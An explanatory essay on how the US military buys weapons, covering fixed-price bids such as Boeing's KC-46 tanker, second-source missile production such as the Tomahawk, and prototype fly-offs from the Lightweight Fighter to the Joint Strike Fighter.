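The Air Force's contract for a new refueling tanker made the contractor bear the cost of a low bid. Boeing won it in February 2011, after a protest had overturned an earlier award and the Air Force had held a new competition. Boeing's KC-46 is based on the 767 airliner, and the company had already sold a small number of 767 tankers abroad, so the project was much less ambitious than the satellites. The plane still needed development to meet the Air Force's requirements, and Boeing had agreed to a fixed price.

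The development contract for the KC-46 tanker was worth $4.9 billion. By October 2022 Boeing had lost more than $6.8 billion on the program, according to Shephard Media's *More fiscal pain for Boeing on KC-46A Pegasus and other key programmes*. Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026) reports that a further loss of $565 million in the last quarter of 2025 brought the total to roughly $8 billion. The main loss Boeing (2026) singled out in its defense results for the second quarter of 2026 was on the next presidential aircraft, and Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026) mentions no new tanker charge in the third quarter.

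The $8 billion includes losses from events that no bidder in 2011 could have been expected to price, so it doesn't measure how far the original bid was wrong. In 2024 Boeing attributed a $0.7 billion charge to a strike and to its decision to stop making the freighter version of the 767. According to Breaking Defense, a $149 million loss in 2025 came largely from a change in how much production cost the company allocated to the tanker. But a firm that offers a fixed price takes on the risk of accidents as well as misjudgments, and should charge for it.

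By Boeing's accounts, the Air Force paid less for its tankers than they cost to build, but the bid had given it a poor idea of that cost. It may pay more next time. Boeing received an order for 15 more KC-46s and hopes for another beyond the current program, according to Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the company as looking forward to an opportunity "where we get to reprice" and to a contract on which it could make money. A higher price would be expected whether the original bid was a buy-in or an honest mistake, since no firm will knowingly repeat a loss of this size.

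### Evidence from many contracts

The satellite and tanker purchases attract attention because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often competition misleads a buyer. There is little direct evidence on major weapons, and the best measurements come from much smaller purchases.

Pentagon offices must advertise most contracts above $25,000 on a government website. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) used this rule to study the effects of advertising. They examined about 86,000 contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000, nearly all of which went to the bidder with the lowest acceptable price. Contracts just above the threshold should closely resemble those just below it, except that offices advertised about 50 percent of those above and 30 percent of those below. From this difference, the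 researchers estimated that advertising brought in roughly 60 percent more bids and lowered prices by about 6 percent, but also made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely.

Advertising a contract seems to increase overruns and delays mainly by changing which firms win, rather than by leading firms that cut their prices to cut corners afterward. When Carril and colleagues compared contracts held by the same firm, the effect of advertising shrank and could no longer be distinguished from zero. The bidders that advertising added had slightly lower production costs but were considerably more prone to overruns. Among both the added bidders and the others, a lower initial cost tended to go with a larger overrun. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, though the data cannot rule out deliberate underbidding.

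The harm was concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases. These also had the largest price cuts, 9.6 percent compared with 4 percent for the simplest quarter. An office that looked only at bids would therefore have concluded that competition worked best where it did the most harm. In the researchers' model, overruns on complex purchases outweigh the savings on price. They estimate that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save the Pentagon $104 million a year. The sample included no weapon systems. A fighter jet is far more complex than anything in it, which suggests a larger problem, but the buyer of a fighter also examines much more than the price.

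Private owners appear to have reached a similar view about complex work. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied building contracts in Northern California awarded by private owners, who may choose a contractor however they like. Owners negotiated with a builder for nearly half of the projects, and were more likely to do so when the building was complex. This is evidence of the owners' judgment, but it does not measure how the same buildings would have turned out under competitive bidding.

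One reason the study gives for that judgment is that competitive bidding can lead firms to hide from the buyer the flaws in the plans that will make their prices wrong. A builder who is negotiating can point out a flaw before the two sides agree on a price, but a bidder who notices the same flaw does better to keep quiet, bid low, and charge for the correction after winning.

### Guarding against a low bid

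A fixed price gives firms a reason to correct their estimates, because they will pay for their own errors. This works only if the winner can survive the loss and the buyer doesn't change the requirement, since every change allows the price to be renegotiated. Levenson reports that executives have said each space competition seems to attract at least one desperate bidder. Such a firm may fail before it delivers. Boeing could absorb its losses on the tanker, even in a quarter of 2022 when it also took charges on four other government programs, including its Starliner crew capsule. A smaller company might have failed and left the Air Force without a supplier.

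To prevent buy-ins, the buyer can also ask for binding prices on the first production lots while the firms are still competing. The winner then cannot make up the loss on a low bid by charging more for those lots. But the firms must set a price for manufacturing something they have not finished designing, so their errors will be larger and the winner's curse will be worse.

Independent estimates give the buyer a cost figure from someone who is not competing for the contract. They require records of what similar systems cost and analysts who know how closely the new system resembles the old ones. They can also be wrong. In 1993, when the C-17 transport aircraft program was in trouble, the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that the last 100 of the 120 planned aircraft would cost $26.3 billion. The Air Force estimated $22.9 billion, and the actual cost was $21.8 billion in the same year's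 dollars. Part of the gap may be due to improvements the contractor made under threat of losing the program, which an estimate based on its past performance would not have included.

In a cost realism analysis, officials estimate what each firm's proposed approach would probably cost. When the contract will reimburse costs, they compare the firms on these estimates. Suppose one firm offers $8.8 billion and another $9.8 billion, and officials find that the lower bidder assumes its programmers will work twice as fast as any have before. If realistic staffing adds $1.5 billion, that firm's estimated cost rises to $10.3 billion, which is more than its rival's offer. For fixed-price contracts, the rules have traditionally let officials count an unrealistic price as a risk but not adjust it.

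These adjustments depend on engineers who can identify the mistaken assumption and estimate its effect on cost. If they merely move each offer toward the government's own estimate, they will penalize a firm that really has found a cheaper method. Levenson warns that innovation is hard to distinguish from optimism when firms must set prices before they develop the product. Boeing's satellite proposal would have posed this problem, because Boeing attributed its low price to new technology.

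The losing bids can also help the buyer estimate the cost. In the example with a true cost of $10 billion, firms that simply bid their estimates will offer $10 billion on average, even if the winning bid is far lower. The spread between the bids also indicates how uncertain the cost is. Some Italian public auctions have made use of the average by discarding the lowest and highest bids and awarding the contract to an offer near the average of the rest. Carril and colleagues cite a study of such auctions in which wider advertising lowered prices without increasing delays. However, the rule gives firms less reason to offer a truly low price. Those auctions also drew about 36 bidders each, while a weapons buyer with only two offers has no other bids to help identify the outlier.

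## Second producers of the same missile

A second producer builds the same missile as the first, from the same drawings, and bids again each year knowing what the last order cost. The buyer can therefore learn whether its price was realistic, which isn't possible with a losing bidder for a new weapon, who never has to build it. If the second producer offers the missile for a fifth less than the first, the first firm's price probably covered more than unavoidable cost. Because the missiles are the same, the buyer also avoids the main difficulty with yardstick pricing, which is that a higher cost may reflect a better product. The Pentagon bought several missiles this way in the 1970s and 1980s and is now trying to revive the practice.

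### Teaching a rival to build it

In leader-follower second sourcing, the firm that designed the missile (the leader) teaches a competitor (the follower) to make it. The leader hands over drawings, specifications and test procedures. It generally has to send engineers too, because the drawings leave out much of what its workers know about making the missile. The follower installs its tooling and receives a small practice order without having to compete for it, known as an educational or directed buy. Once its missiles pass the qualification tests, the two firms bid each year for shares of the order. The lower bidder gets the larger share, and the other gets enough to keep its production line open.

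The leader has little reason to teach the follower well. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a RAND study by Birkler and Large, describes how officials dealt with reluctant suppliers of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Williams International, a small company that made the engine, did not want to license its design. It agreed after officials threatened to develop a different engine, and it received a 12 percent fee on every engine its new rival made. Litton, which made the navigation unit, refused to license its gyroscopes and accelerometers to any outside company, so officials settled for a leader-follower plan in which the follower was Litton's own Canadian company. Litton could point to past cases in which one of its divisions had underbid another, but two divisions with the same owner are a weak check on each other's prices.

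The buyer has more leverage before it chooses a leader. When Boeing and General Dynamics competed in the late 1970s to supply an air-launched cruise missile, both had to price an option under which the winner would teach the loser to build the missile. Boeing won, and officials decided to buy only from Boeing, partly because second suppliers already existed for the engine, the navigation unit and much of the airframe.

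The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 permits second sourcing but does not require it. Under the Act, part of *Public Law 98-369* (U.S. Congress, 1984), an agency "may" exclude a particular firm from a competition to establish or maintain another source. One ground is that the exclusion would increase or maintain competition and probably reduce overall costs. Under current Pentagon guidance, *PGI 206.2*, officials put such a finding in writing. Congress went further than the Act in the 1980s, according to Birkler and Large, by barring spending on the full development of a major weapon until the Pentagon either presented a plan for two producers or certified that the order would be too small to justify them.

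### What it costs to split an order

Workers and managers get better at making a missile as they make more of them. Engineers describe this with a learning curve:

$$c(q) = c_1\,q^{\,b}, \qquad b = \frac{\log s}{\log 2}$$

Here *c*(*q*) is the cost of the *q*th unit, *c*₁ is the cost of the first, and *s* is the slope, the fraction to which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. On a 90 percent curve, *s* is 0.9 and *b* is about −0.152. If the first missile costs $4 million, the 2,000th costs $1.26 million and the 4,000th costs $1.13 million.

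Suppose the buyer splits an order for 4,000 missiles equally between two firms. Each firm stops at its 2,000th missile, which costs 1/0.9 times as much as a sole producer's 4,000th, or about 11 percent more. The total cost of the 4,000 missiles also rises by about 11 percent. If setting up the second firm costs another 2 percent of what the sole producer would have spent, competition must lower both firms' costs to about 12 percent below their learning curves before the buyer saves anything.

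Splitting the order raises the cost more when learning is faster, by about 18 percent on an 85 percent learning curve and 25 percent on an 80 percent curve. A second producer is therefore hardest to justify when the first would have improved quickly by itself. The calculation overstates the loss if the second producer gains some of the first's experience along with the drawings, but it leaves out the overhead of a second factory and the higher unit cost of running each line more slowly.

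### The Tomahawk

General Dynamics originally built the Tomahawk's airframe and McDonnell Douglas its guidance system. The project office wanted a single company to guarantee the whole missile, but General Dynamics would not guarantee its partner's guidance system. In 1981 officials proposed that the two firms exchange technology so that each could build complete missiles. Talks went slowly until officials established that they could give the work to a third company, since neither firm held proprietary rights to the important parts. Each firm then taught the other its technology and learned the other's in return, which gave it more reason to cooperate than a firm that only teaches a second producer.

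The Navy had refused to pay for the transition, so the firms bought the equipment themselves and recovered the expense through the price of later missiles. Each firm was normally guaranteed 30 percent of the annual order, and the two competed for the remaining 40 percent. Neither was ready to compete in 1984, so each received a practice order for 36 units of the part it had not made before. Competition began in the next fiscal year.

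| Fiscal year | Missiles from General Dynamics | Missiles from McDonnell Douglas | Average price, millions of 1985 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 180 | 120 | 1.04 |
| 1986 | 206 | 139 | 0.96 |
| 1987 | 160 | 240 | 0.70 |
| 1988 | 332 | 143 | 0.59 |
| 1989 | 99 | 231 | 0.56 |

The guidance system is the clearest case of a second producer exposing a high price. McDonnell Douglas kept its price for the land-attack version about level from 1982 to 1984, then cut it by 5 percent for the first competitive order. General Dynamics, which had barely begun making the system, bid far less. Its first bid for the antiship version was a price that government analysts had not expected McDonnell Douglas to reach until 1989. The analysts suspected General Dynamics of underestimating the labor, but it cut its price again in each of the next two years. These comparisons rely on estimates, many supplied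 by General Dynamics, because the new fixed-price contracts no longer required the firms to report guidance and airframe costs separately.

General Dynamics was slower to lower the price of its own specialty, the airframe. It reduced its missile price very little until McDonnell Douglas won the larger share in 1987 with a bid about 15 percent lower. The next year, General Dynamics cut its airframe bid by 35 percent. Its order also doubled. By an industry rule of thumb, doubling an order lowers unit cost by about 15 percent, so volume explains some, but probably not all, of the cut.

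Even so, the Navy could not learn from the bids what a Tomahawk cost to make. In 1989 McDonnell Douglas bid 37 percent below its own 1987 price, and Birkler and Large could attribute this only to "a very strong desire to remain competitive." Both firms declined to give the researchers detailed cost data for that year. The Navy knew what price McDonnell Douglas would accept, but not whether the company had found a cheaper method or was taking a loss to stay in the program.

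Competition also made General Dynamics' early forecast look pessimistic. The company's studies had projected a 91.6 percent learning curve for a sole producer. On that curve the 4,000th missile costs 35 percent as much as the first, whereas on an 85 percent curve it costs 14 percent. Birkler and Large list six other missiles built by a single firm, and all of them started on curves of 85 percent or steeper. An analyst with those records could have challenged the 91.6 percent figure before anyone paid for a second set of tools.

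Birkler and Large think the Tomahawk competition clearly saved money but say other programs may not share its advantages. Bringing in a second producer cost less than 2 percent of the projected production cost, annual orders were large, and the project office managed the competition well. Even with these advantages, the program needed about 1,400 missiles to break even, compared with the 500 to 600 that officials had forecast.

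General Dynamics argued that the Navy could have gotten the low prices without the second producer. In 1985 both firms had also offered to fill the whole order, and General Dynamics calculated that accepting its offer would have saved $189 million. The project office accepted the arithmetic but replied that the company had made the offer while facing a rival. In 1988, still facing that rival, General Dynamics bid well below the price it had projected for itself as sole producer.

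### Savings that nobody can observe

To calculate how much a second producer saved the buyer, an analyst needs to know what the first would have charged alone, which nobody can observe. The usual method is to fit a learning curve to the prices of orders placed before competition began, extend it to the end of the program, and compare it with what the buyer paid.

Small choices in drawing the curve greatly change the estimated savings. The Tomahawk office used only the first two orders because it feared that the approach of competition had already lowered the price of the next two, and it got a slope of 87.1 percent. Using all four would have given a slope of 86.1 percent and reduced the estimated savings by about $500 million. Estimates of the program's total savings ranged from $433 million, calculated by General Dynamics, to $1.5 billion, based on the project office's data.

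The same problem affects the figures that made second sourcing popular. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress of evidence that competition saved 25 percent or more on items previously bought from a sole source, and officials quoted the number for decades. A 1974 study put the average at 37 percent. Washington (1997), in *A Review of the Literature*, found that most of the early studies, including the 1974 one, ignored the cost of setting up the competition and looked mainly at small systems and electronic components. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined the prices of four missiles with two producers and found that the government had lost money on all four.

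Studies have disagreed even about whether competition on a particular missile saved or lost money. For the Sparrow AIM-7F, an air-to-air missile, Washington lists one estimate of a 14 percent saving and another of a 25 percent loss. Estimates for the TOW antitank missile all show savings, but they range from 9 to 48 percent. The analysts used different data and counted different costs.

*Competition in Defense Acquisition* (Boger, Greer and Liao, 1989) compares the estimated savings in seven programs with how busy the aerospace industry was at the time.

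| Program | Saving or loss | Industry capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 26% saving | 64% |
| Rockeye bomb | 26% saving | 71% |
| Bullpup missile | 19% saving | 76% |
| Sparrow missile | 25% loss | 82% |
| Sidewinder missile | 71% loss | 82% |
| Shillelagh missile | 5% loss | 87% |
| MK-46 torpedo | 31% loss | 92% |

The three programs that saved money did so when the industry was using less than 80 percent of its capacity, and the four that lost money did so when it was using more. Seven programs is a small sample, and the savings estimates have the usual weakness, but the explanation is plausible. In an example from Boger and colleagues, a firm thinks it has a 50 percent chance of doing a job for $98,000 or less and a 75 percent chance of doing it for $110,000 or less. If it needs the work, it adds 10 percent to the first figure and bids $107,800. If it has plenty of other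 work, it adds 10 percent to the second and bids $121,000. The job costs the same in both cases, so a buyer who treated the bids as evidence of cost would wrongly infer a 12 percent difference.

*Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009) still makes the case for second sourcing. It cites thirteen older estimates of savings between 12 and 52 percent. It calls these savings "net", but they include a 37 percent figure from 1974 that appears to come from the study Washington criticized for leaving out the costs. It also cites a later study of 14 tactical missile programs, which put savings at about 20 percent after allowing for the cost of two producers. In all seven programs for which the paper gives learning rates, the second producer's price fell faster than the first's. But a new producer usually has more left to learn, so its price can fall faster and still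 be higher.

Gansler and colleagues also report that costs grew less in programs with two producers. The six such programs include AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that Hughes designed and Raytheon also built. Mistakes in planning and technical problems raised their production costs by 4.1 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for nineteen programs with one producer. In full development, the figures were 7.4 percent and 29.4 percent. Much of full development is over before a second producer has delivered anything, but the prospect of a rival may have made the designers more careful. The Pentagon may also have chosen its steadiest programs for second sourcing.

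### Bidding for the smaller share

A firm that is guaranteed part of the order may prefer to lose the competition for the larger share. Suppose the buyer wants 400 missiles and guarantees each firm 30 percent of them, and a missile costs either firm $900,000 to make. A firm that has to bid $950,000 to win the larger share earns $50,000 on each of 280 missiles, or $14 million. If it bids $1.05 million and loses, it earns $150,000 on each of 120 missiles, or $18 million. The buyer can then learn almost nothing from the losing bid about what the missile costs to make.

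Boger and colleagues obtained a contractor's bids for a major weapon, which they do not identify. Each year the contractor had to quote a unit price for every share of the order from 20 to 80 percent, in steps of 10. Unit prices should fall as the share grows, because a busy factory is more efficient. But the quotes for the 20 percent share were far higher than the contractor's past costs justified. The quotes also rose again at 70 and 80 percent, where the contractor may have thought its rival could not compete. The second year's bids were higher than the first year's, even after adjusting for inflation. Boger and colleagues call a contractor in this position a "happy loser."

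Harrison (2012) uses game theory in *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* to show how competition can break down. In the model, the buyer pays two firms to develop their own versions of a weapon, and the firms then compete for 100 units on an 85 percent learning curve. With a single order divided 60/40, the buyer pays at least 16 percent more than in the most expensive sole-source case. With three yearly orders divided 80/20, the firms compete only for the first. The winner gains so much experience that the loser can't catch up, so the loser asks the highest price it can for its small share. The winner expects this and raises its own price too.

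The Tomahawk competition went differently. The larger share of the orders switched between the two firms three times in five years. The orders were larger, and the loser never received less than 30 percent, which helped it keep learning. Harrison's main cases also leave out much of what a second producer might reveal. They assume that both firms know each other's costs, that a sole producer learns as fast as two competitors would, and that its profit cannot exceed 10 percent. If the lack of a rival slowed a sole producer's learning, competition would look better.

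In the model, making the last order winner-take-all lowers the minimum the buyer might pay, because it gives the firms a reason to keep bidding low. But it also leaves the buyer with one producer and no rival bid to compare with the next price.

### The return of second sourcing

Second sourcing became rare after the Cold War, when orders shrank, but it is official policy again. A Pentagon memorandum of November 7, 2025 set a "two-to-production" standard, which calls for at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program unless officials grant a waiver. Detailed guidance was due within 180 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025). A draft of the memorandum quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) required the two sources only "through initial production." A second producer that left after initial production might reveal very little, since the Tomahawk's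 large price cuts did not begin until the third year of competition.

The policy is meant to increase capacity as well as lower prices. The war in Ukraine sharply raised demand for guided missiles and their solid rocket motors. In Breaking Defense's *Multi-sourcing, MOSA, and producibility form next-level defense acquisition reform* (2026), former Pentagon official Jerry McGinn writes that government investment has brought several new firms into the rocket motor business, and that the Pentagon has also made a $1 billion agreement with L3Harris, an established supplier. He adds that the demand has worsened shortages of parts further down the supply chain that take a long time to make. Two missile makers may well buy such parts from the same company, as both Tomahawk producers bought a radar seeker from Texas Instruments. Competition between the missile makers then puts no direct pressure on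 that supplier's price.

The same reforms will reduce what the buyer learns from contractors' accounts. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published alongside the memorandum, proposes replacing the government's cost accounting standards with ordinary commercial accounting and cutting back the Truth in Negotiations Act, which makes firms certify their cost data when they negotiate without competition. A buyer with two producers can partly make up for the lost data by comparing their bids, but cannot do so if officials waive the second source.

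## Fly-offs between prototype aircraft

When two firms produce the same missile, the buyer can compare their prices to tell whether one is high, but only after choosing the missile's design. To compare designs before committing to one, the buyer can pay rival firms to build and test working models, which is called competitive prototyping. For aircraft, this contest is called a fly-off, and flight tests partly decide the winner.

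The US Air Force has alternated between testing prototypes and choosing designs on paper. *The Use of Prototypes in Weapon System Development*, a RAND study (Smith, Barbour et al., 1981), counts eleven fighter prototypes that reached flight test in the late 1940s, four of which went into production. By the end of the 1950s, engineers had computers and trusted their calculations more, so the Air Force usually chose a design on paper and went straight to full development. Two aircraft it bought this way, the F-111 fighter-bomber and the C-5 transport, had extraordinary cost growth. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary who revived prototyping in the early 1970s, complained of "excessive reliance on paper studies and paper analysis," according to *David Packard pitches prototyping*, a post on the blog Acquisition Talk.

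### How a fly-off works

One of Packard's projects was the Lightweight Fighter, a small, cheap and very maneuverable aircraft. Smith and colleagues report that the Air Force issued a request in January 1972, with ten pages of main content, and five firms replied. It chose two, paying General Dynamics $37.9 million and Northrop $39.1 million to build and test two aircraft each, with engines paid for separately. The contracts capped what the government would pay but required only a firm's best effort. Officials told bidders they could deliver "a flatbed of bolts" if that was the best they could do for the money. The Air Force relied on rivalry to make the firms work hard, and as late as January 1974 it had only four people working full time on the program.

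In its request, the Air Force ranked the kinds of performance that mattered most: the tightest turn the aircraft could sustain at Mach 1.2 and 30,000 feet, then the same at Mach 0.9, then acceleration from Mach 0.9 to Mach 1.6. It also wanted good handling, a good view from the cockpit, and steady aim in a hard turn.

Eight pilots flew the prototypes: two from each company, and four from the Air Force's test center and combat command. Two more Air Force pilots flew both designs.

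The companies, the test center and the combat command each did about a third of the flying, and an Air Force pilot flew General Dynamics' aircraft as early as its third flight. The two designs went through separate series of tests and never flew against each other, and neither company saw the other's data.

The production aircraft will differ from the prototypes, so a fly-off doesn't choose it directly. In 1974 the Air Force gave each firm another $4 million to prepare a proposal for a production version. It judged these proposals on capability first, then on cost, the risk in the changes from the prototype, and the soundness of the development plan. The flight tests helped evaluators decide how far to trust the proposals. If a firm calculates that its prototype will turn at 9 degrees a second, and it does, the same kind of calculation for a version with a slightly larger wing deserves some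 confidence. It deserves less if the prototype turns at only 8 degrees a second, or if the production version has a completely different wing.

The Air Force also bargained while it still had a choice. According to a Department of Defense (1974) memorandum from that December, officials were expected to finish negotiating and have proposed contracts for both airframes ready before they picked a winner.

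### The Lightweight Fighter

General Dynamics' YF-16 was the more radical design. Its designers made it slightly unstable at subsonic speeds to help it turn, and relied on a computer to keep it under control. The pilot's stick had no mechanical connection to the wings or tail. Northrop's YF-17 had mostly conventional controls but two new engines, whose final version had not yet run on a test stand when Northrop won its contract. The YF-16 used a single F100, which was already flying in the F-15.

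The program began as a technology exploration with no commitment to production. In April 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the services to explore a low-cost fighter that might come out of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition*. Four European countries were also interested but wanted an American decision by January 1975. The Air Force therefore shortened the tests, which had started in February 1974 for the YF-16 and June for the YF-17. By December the YF-16s had made about 320 flights and the YF-17s about 230. Smith and colleagues judge that the two designs still produced comparable amounts of data, partly because a refueling tanker let Northrop's YF-17 pilots do more on each flight.

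The Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975. A general quoted by Aviation Week (1975) said it had outperformed the YF-17 and was about 8 percent cheaper. The National Interest's *The U.S. Air Force Competition That Gave Birth to the F-16* also cites the YF-16's better acceleration, lower weight and proven engine.

The fly-off may have changed which aircraft the Air Force chose. Smith and colleagues report a claim that the YF-17 would probably have won a competition based only on paper designs, because few people would have accepted the technical risks of the YF-16. They find this plausible but admit that it rests on unverifiable anecdotes, and the Air Force did not release the comparative test data. They also think that where test results did change the buyer's choice, the second-best design would probably have been nearly as good.

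The tests revealed many smaller things that analysis had missed:

- What looked like flutter at the YF-16's wing tips was an interaction between the aircraft's motion and its control system, which engineers fixed by adjusting the controls.
- Pilots liked the YF-16's side-mounted stick, which sensed pressure and hardly moved, but needed it to move a little more so that they could feel how much control they were using.
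- The YF-17's doors and panels of composite material frayed at the edges and caught on mechanics' clothing.
- The YF-16's engine once stuck at idle in flight and nearly cost the Air Force the aircraft. Engineers improved the fuel controls, though the F100's other troubles continued for years.

The prototypes could not show how well the production F-16 would fight, because the YF-16 had no full system for aiming weapons and no radar except a simple ranging set on one aircraft. They also provided little information about maintenance. General Dynamics had taken the nose wheel, main wheels and air starter from three different aircraft, and it replaced many such parts for production. It also redesigned the structure so thoroughly that no part was interchangeable between the prototype and the next version. The empty weight rose 11 percent, from 13,295 to 14,738 pounds.

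Despite these changes, the Air Force kept the F-16's outer shape close to the prototype's. The fuselage grew by ten inches, and the wing and tail became slightly larger. Smith and colleagues found that the basic aircraft had only one important new flight problem in full development, a stall with the nose pitched very high, a condition in which nobody had flown the prototypes.

### The loser becomes the F/A-18

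The Navy also needed a fighter, and Congress wanted it to adapt the design that the Air Force selected. The Navy instead chose a larger aircraft derived from the YF-17, because it had decided that no version of the YF-16 would be suitable for aircraft carriers. LTV Aerospace, which had offered a carrier version of the F-16, protested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *F-18 Navy Air Combat Fighter* (1976) summarizes the General Accounting Office's decision rejecting the protest. The office ruled that the Navy could properly choose a different design from the Air Force's and pay more for it.

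The Navy's choice of a design based on the YF-17 showed that an aircraft could lose one fly-off and still suit another buyer. The Air Force had ranked the two designs for its own purposes, and a buyer with other needs could reach a different answer from the same flight data. Those data existed only because the Air Force had paid for both designs to fly, and the Navy would have had much less information about the YF-17 if it had lost as a paper proposal.

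But the Navy was buying the F-18, a carrier version of the YF-17. Senator Daniel Inouye objected at the committee's hearing that the F-18 had never flown and that choosing it violated the principle of "fly before buy." Senator Barry Goldwater estimated that making an aircraft suitable for carriers adds about 10 percent to its weight and requires different engines. The fly-off could not test those changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine nevertheless counts the F-16 and the F/A-18, as the Navy's aircraft became known, among the most successful fighter programs in history, with more than 6,000 built between them.

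### The Advanced Tactical Fighter

The next contest was for a stealthy replacement for the F-15. In 1986 the Air Force chose teams led by Lockheed and Northrop and gave each $691 million. Each team built two prototypes, one with Pratt & Whitney engines and the other with rival engines from General Electric. Lockheed's YF-22 and Northrop's YF-23 flew in the second half of 1990.

In this contest the firms had more control over the tests because each team chose what to demonstrate. Lockheed's team made 74 flights, fired two missiles, and flew the YF-22 with its nose pitched up 60 degrees to the airflow. Northrop's team made 50 flights and attempted neither demonstration, although many observers considered the YF-23 faster and stealthier. Both aircraft cruised at supersonic speed without afterburners, which use a great deal of fuel.

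In April 1991 Air Force Secretary Donald Rice chose Lockheed's aircraft and Pratt & Whitney's engine, saying that they offered better capability at lower cost. The cost and much of the capability were still forecasts, since the prototypes did not carry the full set of sensors and computers that would make the F-22 valuable in combat. The teams had demonstrated their electronics separately, partly aboard converted airliners. Lockheed then changed the wings, tails and cockpit position for the production aircraft.

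The F-22 entered service in December 2005, after long trouble with unstable software. The Air Force had planned to buy 750 and ended up with an operational fleet of 187. Defense Industry Daily's *RAND PAF* contrasts the program's cost growth and delays with the Navy's Super Hornet, an enlarged F/A-18 whose development finished on budget and without significant delay. The Super Hornet was a much easier project, so the comparison does not show that the fly-off failed. But the Navy's engineers had years of experience with the earlier F/A-18, which is far better evidence about upkeep and production than a few dozen prototype flights. *Lessons Learned* (Younossi, Stem and colleagues, 2005), a RAND study of both programs, recommends realistic cost and schedule estimates and close attention to the airframe's weight.

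### The Joint Strike Fighter

Weight was the main problem in the next program. The Pentagon wanted a family of fighters in three versions: one for ordinary runways, one for aircraft carriers, and one for the Marines that could take off in a short distance and land vertically. In 1996 it chose Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build two demonstration aircraft each.

The hardest technical problem was landing vertically. Boeing's X-32 directed the engine's exhaust downward. Lockheed Martin's X-35 used a shaft from the engine to drive a fan behind the cockpit, which was more complicated but was expected to produce more lift. In July 2001 an X-35 made a short takeoff, flew faster than sound and landed vertically, all in one flight. The X-32 also landed vertically, but Boeing had to remove some parts to make it light enough, and its engine tended to suck in its own hot exhaust. Boeing had also redesigned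 the wing and tail after construction began, so its proposed production aircraft looked different from the one that flew.

Officials announced in October 2001 that Lockheed Martin was the clear winner on strengths, weaknesses and risk. The fly-off had given them good evidence about vertical landing. The lift fan worked, and it still works in the production aircraft, the F-35B.

The X-35 was much less informative about the rest of the F-35. It had no internal weapons bays and none of the combat sensors, and its structure did not have to last for thousands of flying hours. Engineers could only estimate how much weight these requirements would add. By 2004 they had found that the F-35B would be more than 2,000 pounds too heavy. Extra weight reduces an ordinary fighter's range and agility somewhat, but an aircraft that lands vertically cannot weigh more than its engine can support. The redesign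 took about a year and a half and cost billions of dollars.

The Pentagon's cost estimate also proved far too low:

| Estimate | Aircraft planned | Total cost of development and purchase | Average per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 2,866 | $233 billion | $81 million |
| March 2012 | 2,457 | $396 billion | $161 million |

These figures include inflation, and the smaller order raised the average by spreading development costs over fewer aircraft. Some of the growth came from starting production before testing was finished. Officials could not have used the prototypes to predict that decision, the cost of upkeep, or the later software trouble, which led the Pentagon to stop accepting new F-35s for a year from July 2023. The estimated cost of operating and maintaining the American fleet over its lifetime rose from about $1.1 trillion in 2018 to almost $1.6 trillion in 2023.

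Choosing Boeing probably would not have avoided the weight problem. Both firms were trying to meet the same requirement for three versions of one aircraft, and neither could win by telling the Pentagon that the requirement was too ambitious. The fly-off let officials compare two designs but gave them much less reason to reconsider the requirement.

A more complete prototype would have given an earlier warning about weight, but it would have cost much more. In the Army's transport helicopter contest in the 1970s, the rival firms built nearly finished aircraft. According to Smith and colleagues, that phase took up 89 percent of the total development budget, compared with 15 percent for the same phase of the Lightweight Fighter program.

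### Do prototypes improve cost estimates?

The F-35 is only one program, but older evidence also suggests that prototypes do little to improve cost estimates. Smith and colleagues compared average cost growth in four programs of the 1970s that had competing prototypes with that in six aircraft programs that had none. They measured growth from the start of full development and adjusted for inflation and changes in quantity.

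| Source of growth | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in estimating | 2% | 4% |
| Engineering changes | 4% | 5% |
| All causes | 17% | 35% |

The bottom row strongly favors prototypes, but most of the gap comes from causes such as schedule changes. Better information should mainly reduce estimating errors and engineering changes, and the two groups hardly differ on those. The programs without prototypes also tended to be older, and costs grow with time. A few months after these figures, one of the helicopter programs reported a larger estimating error, which eliminated the small difference in the first row.

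General Dynamics used the YF-16 to estimate the cost of the F-16, part by part. The Air Force's office had too few people to do the same, so it continued to rely on general formulas based mainly on weight. The prototype therefore improved the seller's knowledge of cost more directly than the buyer's. The F-16's development still cost 28 percent more than the estimate made at its start.

### Building an aircraft to win the test

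A firm that knows what the buyer will measure can build a prototype that does well on those measures and leave other problems for later. This can help it win, as in the Lightweight Fighter competition. General Dynamics made no attempt to save the drawings or tooling from its prototype, the YF-16, for production, which left more money for demonstrating the design. Northrop, which lost, built a structure closer to a production aircraft. General Dynamics also sent its project manager and about 350 employees to the test site, where they could fix problems quickly, while Northrop sent fewer than 100. This was not dishonest, since the Air Force had told both firms not to count on production. But some of the YF-16's success may have been due to how well General Dynamics supported the tests.

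Even so, a flying aircraft is much harder to misrepresent than a document. A firm can assume an optimistic figure for drag in a proposal, but it cannot make a prototype turn more tightly than its wings and engine allow. A flight test therefore produces verifiable evidence, especially when the buyer's own pilots are in the cockpit. But the buyer can verify only the prototype's performance. The claim that a production aircraft will perform the same way is still a forecast by a firm that wants the contract.

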